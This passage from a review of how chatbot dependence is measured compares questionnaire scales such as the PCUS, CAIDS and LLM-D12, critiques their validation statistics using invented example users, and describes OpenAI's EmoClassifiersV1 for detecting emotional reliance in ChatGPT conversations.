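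In the last row, the chatbot item is much easier to meet than the gaming criterion. Someone who puts off a tax return because of an interesting conversation can agree that the chatbot makes them procrastinate, even if their job and marriage are not at risk. The remaining PCUS item, about opening the chatbot without meaning to, is closer to habit than to any of the nine symptoms. None of the items specifies a time period, whereas the gaming criteria apply to the past year.

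Published accounts differ on the highest possible score for the original Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. Both Yankouskaya and colleagues and Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026), in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, describe it as 11 items with four possible answers each, which gives a range of 11 to 44. Vasiliu also describes four possible answers but reports a range of 11 to 55, which would require five. The range of 11 to 55 is correct for some later versions that have five possible answers, including the Turkish form by Tiring and İslamoğlu and the questionnaire in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*.

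The mistake could easily mislead someone comparing two studies. On the original scale, a person who agrees with all 11 items but strongly agrees with none scores 33. On a five-point version, a person who chooses the middle answer every time also scores 33. A published PCUS average therefore means little unless the researchers also report how many answers people could choose from.

Yu, Chen and Yang developed the scale with 1,040 Taiwanese adults. According to Vasiliu, it had high internal consistency and good test–retest reliability (people got similar scores when they took it again). Scores were higher among men, people who spent more time on ChatGPT, and people who were more depressed. The link with depression could arise because problematic use does harm or because depressed people turn to ChatGPT for relief, especially since one item is about using it to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

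### The PUCAI-6

Hu, Mao and Kim (2023) adapted the six-item Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence scale (PUCAI-6) from the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which has one item for each of Griffiths's six components of addiction. People rate how often each statement applies to them, from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often). The total can range from 6 to 30, though some researchers report the average instead.

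Two later studies used what appears to be the same scale with "generative AI" in place of "conversational AI", which extends it from conversation to any use of generative AI, including making pictures. An item about relapse in *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* reads "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success". An item about tolerance in *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* reads "I felt an urge to use GAI more and more."

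The answer options do not include "never". A user who has never tried to cut down has to choose "very rarely" and gets the same score as someone who tried once and failed. Each component also has only one item, so if a person misreads the item about conflict, for instance, no other item can correct the error.

In its favour, the scale takes about a minute and its answers are fairly consistent. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* reported an alpha of 0.85 among 677 people and found that a one-factor model fitted well (CFI 0.99, RMSEA 0.07). Scores correlated at 0.35 with intolerance of uncertainty, which is difficulty coping with not knowing what will happen. Hu, Mao and Kim linked problematic use with social anxiety and loneliness. The format closely follows the social media scale, so a researcher can give people both and see whether the same people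 score high on each.

### The CAIDS

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, objected that scales adapted from ones for smartphones and social media neglect what is distinctive about using chatbots, such as letting them do one's thinking. They also objected to relying on a single total score. They started developing their own scale, the CAIDS, by interviewing users.

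In one study, 64 Chinese college students rated how dependent they felt on conversational AI from 1 to 9, and researchers interviewed the 31 who scored above the group's average of 7.88. These students described familiar signs of addiction, but also a feeling of intimacy with the chatbot and a growing laziness about thinking for themselves. Because the researchers interviewed only students who felt very dependent, they could not tell which of these experiences are also common among less dependent students.

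From the interviews and older questionnaires they wrote 51 items, covering eight areas. Exploratory analysis of answers from 547 students reduced these to 20 items in four groups:

- Uncontrollability (five items) covers difficulty in controlling use, but also frequent use and tolerance.
- Withdrawal symptoms are unpleasant feelings when the chatbot is unavailable, for example because the server has crashed.
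- Mood modification is using the chatbot to feel better.
- Negative impact (six items) covers conflict with relationships and other activities, and declining abilities.

People answer from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). The four-part structure fitted the answers of another 687 students acceptably, with a CFI of 0.92 and an RMSEA of 0.07. Alphas for the total score and the four parts were between 0.86 and 0.94, and alpha for the total score was 0.96 in two later samples.

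Anyone who uses the scale should check which version of the paper they have. The table that matches items to factors first appeared with its column headings in the wrong order (Chen, Wang and colleagues, *Correction*, 2025). A researcher who followed that table would have reported the six items about negative impact as a measure of uncontrollability.

The separate scores turn out to be more informative than the total. In a further sample of 892 students, Chen and colleagues compared each part with other questionnaires about the students' lives:

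| CAIDS score | Correlation with depression | With sleep problems | With well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollability | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Withdrawal symptoms | 0.41 | 0.35 | −0.11 |
| Mood modification | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Negative impact | 0.54 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Total | 0.43 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

Students who used chatbots to improve their mood reported about the same well-being as students who did not. The total score also had almost no correlation with well-being, though a weak negative association (−0.14) appeared once the researchers allowed for background and amount of use. Negative impact had the strongest connection with every kind of trouble, including a correlation of 0.78 with difficulties in friendships. Part of this connection is almost automatic because several of the negative impact items are about damage to relationships, so a student whose friendships are suffering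 may be reporting the same problem twice.

The uncontrollability score can also mislead, because its name suggests a more serious problem than its items cover. A student who uses a chatbot for every assignment, and uses it more each term, could score well above the minimum without ever having tried to stop.

### The LLM-D12 and other scales of dependence

The LLM-D12 gives two scores, one for practical and one for emotional dependence. Its developers think classic addiction symptoms are a poor fit for chatbot use, since people may turn to chatbots for efficiency or support without anything being wrong. They therefore treat a high score as a level of reliance that could become a problem in some circumstances, not as a sign of disorder in itself.

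Six items measure instrumental dependency, mostly in making decisions (e.g., "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy"). The other six measure relationship dependency, and cover sharing details of one's private life, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, and feeling less alone. One of these six has reversed wording, so people who use the chatbot solely as a tool should agree with it. Respondents rate all 12 items from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), so the score for each half can range from 6 to 36.

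Yankouskaya and colleagues recruited British adults aged 18 to 45 through a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed answers from 526 of them. Participants had to use a chatbot almost daily or feel significantly dependent on one. Most used ChatGPT, and over half used a chatbot several times a day. Their average scores therefore can't be used to judge what is normal for occasional users.

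Alpha was 0.84 for the instrumental half and 0.91 for the relationship half, but two of the relationship items are very similar, and such repetition raises alpha. One is about feeling less alone when the user needs to talk to someone, and the other is about feeling less alone in a way that reduces the need to talk to others. These two items had the highest loadings of all 12, meaning they were the most strongly related to their factor.

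The second item also combines two ideas. Helen, for example, feels less alone because of her companion chatbot but still looks forward to ringing her brother on Sundays. She would have to choose which part to answer. A researcher studying whether chatbots take the place of other people would want to know about the part she ignored.

Both halves correlated positively with trust in the chatbot, acceptance of AI and a general measure of internet addiction. Trust and internet addiction correlated more strongly with instrumental dependency than with relationship dependency. People who used chatbots more often, and those who used voice as well as text, also had higher instrumental scores. These results help to show that the two halves measure different things, but the comparison measures did not include loneliness, sleep or well-being, so the results are little help in judging whether a high scorer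 is worse off.

The eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale (AICD) by Zhang and colleagues is simpler. Each item is answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the answers are added into a single total from 8 to 56. Yankouskaya and colleagues describe it as a measure of information-seeking, getting tasks done and overall intensity of use, with no emotional component. Yet Vasiliu quotes one item as "If unable to use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable", which could reflect either practical or emotional reliance. An accountant might feel anxious without a chatbot because she has a report due, and a lonely user because he has nobody else to talk to, but both would get the same score on this item. Vasiliu reports that the scale has good reliability and validity.

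The LLM Dependence Scale makes a similar division, with one score for "functional" dependence and one for "existential" dependence. These names can mislead because, as Dagnino and colleagues point out, addiction researchers normally use "functional dependence" for dependence that impairs a person's functioning. In this scale it means trust in the model's output, and the signs of addiction, including impairment, come under existential dependence. Yankouskaya and colleagues add that existential dependence also covers identity and companionship, so a high score might reflect an intense friendship with the model or impaired functioning.

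Two newer scales, both from 2026, move further away from the addiction model. One, for university students, covers adaptive as well as problematic use. The other, the HAABI, measures affective bonding with AI, so it is more relevant to research on attachment.

The main scales differ as follows:

| Scale | Items | Answers | Range of scores | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCUS | 11 | Agreement, 1–4 | 11–44 | One total |
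| PUCAI-6 | 6 | Frequency, 1–5 | 6–30 | One total |
| CAIDS | 20 | Agreement, 1–6 | 20–120 | Uncontrollability, withdrawal, mood modification, negative impact |
| LLM-D12 | 12 | Agreement, 1–6 | 6–36 for each half | Instrumental, relationship |
| AICD | 8 | Agreement, 1–7 | 8–56 | One total |

### One programmer, three scales

Graham, another invented user, is a programmer who has a chatbot open from nine to six. It writes most of his code, which he checks. He also asks it which software library to use and how to lay out a project, even when he could work it out himself. If the service goes down, he gets irritable because his work stops. At six he shuts his laptop and doesn't think about the chatbot until morning. He sleeps well, has never tried to cut down, and feels no attachment to it.

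On the PCUS, Graham strongly agrees that he spends more and more time on the chatbot (4). He agrees that he is irritable without it (3) and that he often opens it without meaning to (3). He strongly disagrees with the other eight items (1 each), so his total is 10 + 8 = 18, seven points above the minimum.

On the LLM-D12, he agrees to some degree with all six instrumental items. He gives a 5 to the items about feeling less confident when deciding something without the chatbot, feeling uneasy when doing so, and finding tasks more rewarding with it. He gives a 6 to both items about turning to it for help with decisions and a 4 to the one about losing track of time, so his instrumental score is 31 out of 36. He gives a 1 to five of the six relationship dependency items. The other item, about using the chatbot solely as a tool, is reverse-scored, so his 6 counts as 7 − 6 = 1. His relationship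 dependency score is therefore 6, the lowest possible.

The third scale, a five-item measure of emotional dependence, appears alongside the PCUS items in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. It comes from work on affective dependence, which usually concerns relationships between people, and one item is about unbearable emptiness when the chatbot "distances itself". Answers run from 1 to 5. Graham gives a 1 to the emptiness item, to being unable to bear losing access, and to being emotionally dependent. But he truthfully gives a 5 to always needing the chatbot to be available, and a 4 to needing it more than others need theirs.

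| Measure | Graham's score | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| PCUS | 18 | 11–44 |
| LLM-D12, instrumental | 31 | 6–36 |
| LLM-D12, relationship | 6 | 6–36 |
| Emotional dependence | 12 | 5–25 |

He scores low on the PCUS because most of its items are about distress, loss of control or harm, and he has little of any of these. He scores high on the instrumental half of the LLM-D12 because its items are about relying on the chatbot for decisions, which he does all day. His score for emotional dependence is harder to justify, because he feels nothing for the chatbot but is about a third of the way up that scale, compared with about a fifth of the way up the PCUS. Every point above the minimum comes from two items about need, neither of which mentions an emotion.

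Adding the two halves of the LLM-D12 into a single total would hide the difference between instrumental and relationship dependency. Graham would get 37, and so would someone who scored 6 for instrumental and 31 for relationship dependency, who might confide in the chatbot every night and never ask it for advice.

Real users resemble Graham in some ways. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. One was a programmer who used a chatbot to write large parts of code they would once have written alone, and their own coding skills were beginning to weaken. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, such as talking to favourite characters.

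The researchers also gave participants items from several existing scales, including the PCUS. The items on problematic use had four answer options. Even among the 74, the typical answer was "strongly disagree" for losing sleep, losing interest in other activities and hiding the amount of use, and a milder disagreement for procrastination and relieving anxiety. The typical participant in this group also disagreed with "I rely too much on AI chatbots".

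Milton and colleagues conclude that current scales do not match what young adults mean by dependence. Participants took it to mean using chatbots constantly, saving effort, and handing over learning and decisions. But the scales may not be at fault, because the researchers had mentioned that people can be "dependent" on glasses, to avoid suggesting that dependence is always bad. Someone can need glasses every day without relying on them too much, and some of the 74 participants may have meant the same about chatbots. If so, they should score low on a scale of problematic use.

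The PCUS items do not cover one possible harm, the programmer's fading skills. Graham may be losing skills too, but his score of 18 would not show it. The negative impact part of the CAIDS would be a better choice here because it covers declining abilities as well as conflict with other people.

### Matching the scale to the purpose

The PUCAI-6 is the shorter scale, which makes it the most practical choice for a long survey in which chatbot use is only one of many topics. It also suits a study of whether problematic chatbot use is distinct from problematic social media use. The PCUS has more items about specific consequences, including lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down, and is better when problematic use is the main subject. A researcher who wants to compare results with those of the Taiwanese study should keep the original four answer options. Both scales include using the chatbot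 to feel better, so it is worth publishing the answers to each item as well as the total to show how much of a high average comes from using the chatbot for comfort.

Universities that want to know whether chatbots are affecting students' work, sleep or friendships would learn more from the CAIDS, if they report its four parts separately. The scale was developed with Chinese college students, so a university elsewhere would first have to check that the translated items are still valid.

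The LLM-D12 is the most useful of these scales for an office where everyone uses a chatbot for work, because it separates people who use the chatbot as a work tool from people who treat it as a companion. The AICD is shorter, but it gives only a single total, so an employer could not tell whether staff were attached to the chatbot or were just using it to meet deadlines.

Emotional dependence is the hardest of these patterns to measure with one scale. The relationship half of the LLM-D12 is a reasonable measure of emotional reliance, but its items don't measure whether the person could give up the chatbot. The five-item scale of emotional dependence covers distress at losing the chatbot, though a researcher should look separately at the two items that raised Graham's score. Neither scale covers lost sleep or trouble at work. A study of companion chatbot users would therefore do best to combine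 both scales with a questionnaire on how people are functioning, preferably one that doesn't mention chatbots, so that people don't have to decide whether the chatbot caused their problems.

A clinician seeing one patient has less need for a total score. If the patient filled in the 11-item PCUS, the answers about sleep and trying to cut down would give the clinician somewhere to start, whatever the total.

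## Checking that a questionnaire measures what it claims

Anyone who judges a scale by its items assumes that people's answers reflect what the scale is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which they do. No single statistic can establish it, so researchers run several checks, and a scale can pass some and fail others.

### Does the structure hold up in new samples?

If a questionnaire's items measure one thing, they should form one factor wherever researchers use them, including in translation. Tiring and İslamoğlu tested this for the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) in Turkey. Five translators put the items into Turkish, and five others, who had not seen the original, translated them back into English so experts could check the meaning. The researchers then tested a one-factor model on answers from 301 adults.

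The one-factor model fitted badly. Its CFI was 0.819, when the usual minimum is 0.90, and its RMSEA was 0.178, more than double the usual maximum of 0.08. The published chi-square of 2,319.7 seems to belong to the baseline model, which treats the items as unrelated, because it has 55 degrees of freedom and a one-factor model of 11 items has 44. The CFI implies a chi-square of about 454 for the one-factor model, whereas a correct model would give about 44.

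The test was also easy to pass, because Tiring and İslamoğlu used the same 301 people for the exploratory and confirmatory analyses. A model usually fits the answers it was based on better than new ones.

Tiring and İslamoğlu nevertheless conclude that the Turkish version is valid and reliable. Its alpha was high, at 0.91, but a high alpha cannot make up for poor fit because alpha depends only on the number of items and their average correlation. Suppose six of the 11 items correlate at 0.8 with one another, as do the other five, but items from different groups correlate at only 0.2. The questionnaire would measure two things, yet its alpha would still be 0.91.

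The sample may have raised alpha too. Although all 301 participants had confirmed that they were active ChatGPT users, 105 reported zero hours of use. Some probably rounded down from a few minutes. People who barely use ChatGPT will strongly disagree with almost every item, and a large group of them makes the items look closely related.

The LLM-D12, which scores instrumental and relationship dependency separately, did better in Turkish. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, tested it on 387 adults who used a chatbot daily or relied on one to a meaningful extent. The two-factor model fitted the data well after the researchers removed a reverse-worded item that combines three statements: the person does not expect the chatbot to understand them, does not discuss feelings with it, and uses it only as a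 tool. Someone who complains to a chatbot every night without expecting it to understand would agree with the first statement but not the second, so no single answer would be accurate.

Coşkun Aslan and colleagues also gave the questionnaire to 55 of the participants again a week later and found the scores satisfactorily stable. This shows that the answers do not just depend on a participant's mood that day, but a week is too short to show whether dependency lasts.

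In Spain, *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) kept the awkward item, which had the weakest loading of the 12. The CFI of 0.91 was just acceptable, but the RMSEA was 0.10. The researchers argue that RMSEA can be misleadingly high in models with few degrees of freedom, and they give more weight to the other indices. This is not very convincing, because the model has 53 degrees of freedom and they themselves used an RMSEA of 0.08 to represent a poorly fitting model when planning their sample size. Even the lower end of their 90% confidence interval, 0.089, is above that.

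In the Spanish data, two factors did describe the answers much better than one. Putting all 12 items on a single factor raised the chi-square by 488. The results are therefore good evidence that relying on a chatbot for decisions differs from relying on it for company, but weaker evidence that these 12 items measure the two separately. They are also a real example of the problem with alpha, which was 0.89 for all 12 items together even though two factors fit better than one.

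The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale (AICD) gives a single total score, so the items in its Spanish version needed to form one factor. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, 2026) tested the Spanish version on 200 students in one Paraguayan city. The CFI was excellent, at 0.994, but the RMSEA was 0.081. The researchers set 0.08 as the upper limit of acceptable fit in their methods, yet in their results they call 0.081 acceptable because it is below 0.10. The 0.001 difference is trivial, but the small sample is a larger problem. With only 200 students, the 90% confidence interval for the RMSEA runs from 0.050 to 0.111, so the true fit could be good or poor.

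Two of the AICD items, one about keeping chatbots open in the background and one about spending more and more time on them, were also more closely related than the model predicted. The researchers could have improved the fit by allowing for this, but they had no theoretical reason to do so and did not change the model.

| Version | People tested | CFI | RMSEA | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCUS, Turkish | 301 adults | 0.819 | 0.178 | 0.91 |
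| LLM-D12, Turkish (11 items) | 387 adults | 0.993 | 0.073 | 0.83 instrumental, 0.88 relationship |
| LLM-D12, Spanish | 386 adults in Spain | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.86 instrumental, 0.85 relationship |
| AICD, Spanish | 200 students in Paraguay | 0.994 | 0.081 | 0.83 |

The version with the worst fit has the highest alpha. The two CFIs above 0.99 are weaker evidence of good fit than they seem, because both come from estimation methods designed for ordered answers such as "disagree" and "agree". These methods tend to produce higher CFIs than the traditional method. Tran and colleagues appear to have used the traditional method, so removing one item may not be the only reason the Turkish LLM-D12 fitted better than the Spanish.

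### Do the items match the definition?

A questionnaire can have a perfect factor structure and still measure the wrong thing. Dagnino and colleagues looked for this problem in 37 studies by comparing each study's definition of its subject with what its items covered. They sorted the definitions into three strands: behavioural addiction or compulsive use, cognitive over-reliance (letting AI replace one's own skills and judgement), and psychological and emotional dependence. They then classified the items separately, where they could find them.

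The table below counts the studies in each combination. A few studies appear more than once because they fit more than one category.

| What the study set out to examine | Addiction or compulsive-use items | Cognitive reliance items | Emotional dependence items | Mixed or unclear items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction or compulsive use | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Cognitive over-reliance | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
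| Emotional dependence | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No definition given | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Only one of the six studies of emotional dependence used items that clearly matched that concept. It applied a theory of love to ChatGPT and examined how intimacy, passion and commitment might lead to emotional dependence. Four others used items about addiction or compulsive use. One of these, a study of adolescents, adapted its questionnaire from a smartphone addiction scale. If lonely teenagers scored higher on it, that would be evidence about compulsive use, but perhaps not about whether they go to a chatbot for comfort.

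Dagnino and colleagues found three recurring faults. One is that some scales add up answers about different things. In a study of students' learning, one set of items included "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". A student could agree with the last item because ChatGPT is quicker than the library, and her answer would raise her dependence score as much as agreeing that she finds it difficult to stop.

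Other scales have items that only loosely fit their names, such as the "functional dependence" score, which mostly reflects trust in the model's answers. Researchers also use a scale developed for one idea to measure another, so two studies can report results for the same scale but mean different things by it.

The Turkish PCUS study shows how this can affect validation. Tiring and İslamoğlu cited a correlation with scores on a five-item AI dependence scale as further evidence that their version was valid. Dagnino and colleagues list that scale's components as feeling vulnerable, worrying about one's relevance and performance, needing to maintain an up-to-date image, seeking approval from others, and fearing that one will become obsolete. A student afraid of falling behind her classmates could score high on all five without ever having struggled to stop using ChatGPT. The correlation is therefore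 weak evidence that the PCUS measures loss of control.

The mismatch in four out of six studies is too large to be explained by a few debatable classifications, although deciding what an item measures takes judgement, and Dagnino and colleagues accept that other reviewers might have classified some studies differently. The mismatch probably arose because researchers had addiction scales ready to adapt but no such scales of emotional dependence. One study of AI friendship apps, for example, included seven items from a scale of fast-food addiction. Researchers now have more choice than the table suggests, because the review's search ended in July 2025, before the LLM-D12 appeared in a journal.

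### Enthusiasm, usefulness and trust

People who use chatbots heavily because they find them useful should score low on a measure of problematic use. Few studies have tested this directly, but the correlations in the validation studies provide some indirect evidence.

Tran and colleagues tested whether five other measures were associated with higher LLM-D12 scores in Spain, adjusting each for the other four. People whose trust in their chatbot was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.28 standard deviations higher on instrumental dependency and 0.21 higher on relationship dependency. The corresponding figures for a short internet addiction test were 0.25 and 0.27. People who were more accepting of AI also scored higher on both types of dependency.

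The researchers treat the association with trust as evidence for the scale, since people rely more on things they trust. That is reasonable if the scale measures reliance, but the same association would be a concern if it were meant to measure problematic use. Suppose Graham, the programmer who uses a chatbot all day, gets a new version that makes fewer mistakes. He would trust it more and consult it more often, so his instrumental score would go up, although nothing in his life had got worse. The association with internet addiction is better evidence of a problem, because that test asks about harms such as neglecting household chores to spend more time online. However, the scale was associated about as strongly with trust as with internet addiction.

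Milton and colleagues found something similar among young Americans. The 74 who considered themselves dependent on chatbots were more positive about AI than the other 216. They were more likely to find chatbots exciting, to want to use them at work and to think society would benefit from them. Of the eight problematic-use items the researchers compared, only "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" clearly separated the groups. Absorption could be a sign of trouble, but people also become absorbed in ordinary activities such as reading novels or doing crosswords.

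Dagnino and colleagues recommend that new scales measure how much people use AI separately from whether that use causes impairment or distress. They compare much of what researchers call AI dependence to relying on a calculator or a search engine. A scale built this way would give Graham a high score for use and a low one for harm, rather than a single total that someone would have to interpret.

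### When two questionnaires ask the same thing

Many studies report that people who score high on chatbot dependence are also more anxious, lonely or depressed. Some of these correlations arise partly because the two questionnaires being compared share content. For example, Dagnino and colleagues describe a study that examined whether dependence was associated with anxiety over AI, using a dependence scale that already included items about anxiety over AI. In another study, students who were confident in their academic ability appeared to be more over-reliant on AI, but the measure of confidence mixed students' belief in themselves with their belief that AI was effective.

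The size of this effect depends on how much of the scale overlaps. Suppose a dependence scale has five items. Two of them are really about anxiety and correlate at 0.6 with an anxiety questionnaire, while the other three have no connection with it. If the five items correlate with one another at 0.4 on average, the correlation between the total and anxiety is:

(0.6 + 0.6) / √(5 + 5 × 4 × 0.4) = 1.2 / √13 ≈ 0.33

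All of the 0.33 correlation comes from two questions, yet it is large enough to publish as a finding about dependence. With one such item out of 11, the correlation would be only about 0.08, so the PCUS item about relieving helplessness or anxiety is unlikely, on its own, to explain a strong association with depression. The correlation between the CAIDS negative impact score and difficulties in friendships is more suspect because several of the items overlap.

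The Spanish AICD passed this check. Its first item is about feeling anxious or uncomfortable without chatbots, yet total scores correlated at only 0.07 with a standard anxiety questionnaire and 0.10 with a short depression measure. On a scale from 8 to 56, students who screened positive for anxiety averaged 23.8, compared with 20.7 for the others. Once Barrios and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, type of university and field of study, anxiety no longer predicted dependence. The AICD is evidently not just an anxiety scale, but the result leaves open whether students with high scores have anything wrong with them.

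Researchers can reduce the problem by removing the overlapping items and recalculating the correlation. If loneliness still correlates with dependence without any of the items about feeling less alone, the finding is much stronger. Publishing the correlation for each item would let readers check this.

### Do people understand the items as intended?

Factor analysis cannot detect an item that everyone misunderstands in the same way, so researchers have to ask people what they think the question means. Tiring and İslamoğlu did this by interviewing 20 people about whether the Turkish items were clear and relevant, and made small changes to the wording. Such interviews can catch a confusing phrase, but because they start from the researchers' items, they are less likely to reveal that people understand the whole subject differently from the researchers.

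Milton and colleagues started from users' ideas instead. They recruited their 290 young adults between June and August 2025 through a newsletter for interns and a website that pays research participants. The participants described in their own words what it means to depend on a chatbot and what behaviour shows it. Those who knew someone they considered dependent also described that person.

The researchers call the three main themes "chronic use" (turning to a chatbot first, for almost everything), "efficiency" (often reviewing the chatbot's work instead of doing it oneself) and "delegation" (leaving learning, decisions and the handling of emotions to the chatbot). One participant had relied on AI completely to pass a maths class, and another felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. People also said that their skills had weakened and that they had then lost confidence.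 One said that tackling a new problem without a chatbot had become much more intimidating, even though they knew they could do it.

These themes fit some of the numbers. People who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while those who didn't used them several times a week. Session length was hardly related to whether people called themselves dependent. A questionnaire that asks about long sessions would therefore miss much of what these young adults mean by dependence.

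Their understanding of emotional dependence was closer to the researchers'. Even the 74 typically disagreed strongly with "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots", which makes sense given how few of them used chatbots for companionship. They seem to have distinguished emotional dependence from the dependence they had just reported. The word "dependent" on its own is more ambiguous than an item about a specific event, such as trying to cut down and failing.

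Milton and colleagues want future measures to draw on all three themes, as well as on fading skills, lost confidence and effects on social connection. This conflicts with Dagnino and colleagues' advice, because chronic use and efficiency describe how much people use chatbots and why, which doesn't imply harm. A scale that added them to a dependence total would once again give high scores to contented heavy users. Fading skills and lost confidence are more promising, since they are possible harms. But Milton and colleagues can't show that anyone's skills declined, because they relied on short written answers and didn't test the participants.

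### What is still missing

The most important missing evidence is an independent judgement of who has a problem. A researcher could give a questionnaire to several hundred people, have clinicians interview them without seeing their scores, and compare the results. None of the four adaptation studies did this. They compared their scales with other questionnaires filled in at the same sitting, so a person inclined to agree with everything would score high on both. Usage records would help too, but they could confirm only how much and when people use a chatbot, not whether it harms them.

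Researchers also need to test whether scores mean the same thing in different countries, a property called measurement invariance. They fit the same model to data from two countries and add restrictions one at a time. First, the items must form the same factors in both countries. Then each item must be equally strongly related to its factor in both. Finally, people with the same level of dependency must give the same answer to each item on average, whichever country they are in. Unless this last condition holds, a difference in average scores might only show that people in one country talk more freely about their private lives.

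Tran and colleagues found factors and alphas similar to those of the British and Arabic versions of the LLM-D12. This is encouraging, but they only compared the figures side by side and did not run the formal test. They also noticed that the item about sharing details of one's private life was less closely related to relationship dependency in Spain. The formal test would show whether this item works differently across countries, and until someone runs it, it is too early to rank countries by their LLM-D12 scores. Barrios and colleagues call for the same kind of test between men and women and between academic subjects.

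The samples are narrow as well. Of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, 17 came from China, four from Peru and three from the Philippines. Academic stress may look like a major cause of AI dependence partly because researchers have mostly studied students. The LLM-D12 studies were not limited to students, but the researchers selected people who already used chatbots often or felt dependent on them. These studies include few users of companion chatbots. In the Paraguayan sample, only ten of the 200 students used chatbots mainly for emotional support, so the study shows very little about how the AICD works for people like Helen, who talks to a chatbot every evening because she is lonely.

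The developers of these scales can fairly reply that they meant them for research, not diagnosis. Tran and colleagues describe the LLM-D12 as an initial attempt to measure dependency and say it would be premature to treat dependency as inherently problematic, since there is little evidence so far that it harms well-being, thinking or social life. Barrios and colleagues point out that the AICD has no clinical cut-off and advise against using it to screen students for anxiety or depression. Researchers also need some way of measuring dependency before they can find out whether it does harm.

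This is a good response to the criticism that the scales cannot identify patients. It is a weaker response to the criticism that they may measure something other than dependence, which matters just as much in research. A year-long study will give misleading results if its "dependence" score mostly measures trust in the product. The scales' intended limits are also easy to overlook. Tran and colleagues themselves present the Spanish LLM-D12 as a validated tool for practitioners as well as researchers, and a busy counsellor may not read the limitations section.

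## Detecting emotional reliance in conversations with classifiers

Questionnaires depend on people noticing their own behaviour and describing it honestly. A company that runs a chatbot can also examine what people write to it. Researchers use classifiers for this because having staff read millions of private conversations would be slow and intrusive. Most of these classifiers are language models given a written instruction to look for one sign, such as a user asking for comfort.

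### How EmoClassifiersV1 works

One of the best-documented examples is EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 classifiers that OpenAI built. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used it to find "affective cues", meaning signs that emotion plays a meaningful part in an exchange. It works in five steps:

1. A language classifier sets aside conversations that are not in English.
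2. Five broad classifiers each label the whole conversation. They cover loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use, and potential dependence on the chatbot for emotional support.
3. Twenty narrower classifiers cover specific signs. Twelve apply to the user's messages, six to the chatbot's, and two to a message and its reply together. Each is linked to one or more of the broad classifiers and runs only if at least one of those has fired. Otherwise the program records the sign as absent.
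4. Each narrower classifier that runs labels the relevant messages one by one. If any one of them gets a "yes", the whole conversation counts as showing the sign.
5. For each user, the researchers calculate the share of conversations that show the sign. Someone with 40 conversations, six of which include a request for comfort, scores 15% for seeking support.

All the narrower classifiers use the same form of prompt. It starts with a statement that the model is analysing the emotional content of chatbot conversations, followed by one question. For the sign called "Prefer Chatbot", the question is whether the user expresses a preference for the chatbot over humans for emotional discussions, with the example "It's easier to talk to you than to my friends." Under the general rules that follow, the model should ignore any story or image that the user wants help creating, and should answer "no"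 if there is no emotional content. It may also answer "no" if a message is too short to judge. Next comes a snippet of conversation, with asterisks around the label of the last message. The model should judge only that message and use the earlier ones as context. The prompt ends with the question again and a request for "yes", "no" or "unsure".

The broad classifiers save a lot of computing. In the main study, OpenAI ran about 36 million classifications on just over 3 million conversations, or about 12 per conversation instead of 25. But if the broad classifiers wrongly pass over a conversation, the narrower ones never examine it. Suppose someone remarks, halfway through a long request for recipes, that the chatbot is easier to talk to than her friends. If the broad classifiers treat the conversation as being about cooking, her remark will go undetected.

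Most of the 20 signs fit emotional reliance better than emotional dependence. Helen's evening conversations would often trigger "Sharing Problems" and "Seeking Support", although nothing in her life is going wrong. "Affectionate Language" can fire on "Thank you for being here". Only a few signs are closer to dependence, including a fear of addiction, a preference for the chatbot over people, and distress when the chatbot is unavailable. The distress prompt also covers frustration when the chatbot fails to serve the user's purpose, so Graham, the programmer, could trigger it by swearing at bad code, provided a broad classifier had fired first.

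Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples but do not report its precision or recall. They accept that the classifiers will sometimes be wrong, and treat the results as descriptions of general patterns rather than precise accounts of individual conversations.

They later built a larger set, EmoClassifiersV2, with 53 classifiers. Each has its own validation set and clarifying criteria, and many can be run with several wordings of the same question to reduce errors. V2 has no broad classifiers to filter conversations first, so it avoids the recipe problem but costs much more to run. The researchers used it only on conversations from their accompanying 28-day trial, so the results for ordinary ChatGPT users all come from the first version.

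### The study of ordinary ChatGPT users

The researchers first tested the classifiers on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Most of the classifiers fired between three and ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. People who want an emotional conversation may choose voice, so this difference does not show that speaking aloud makes people more emotional. The main study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT and it answers aloud. The researchers ran the classifiers on transcripts of these conversations.

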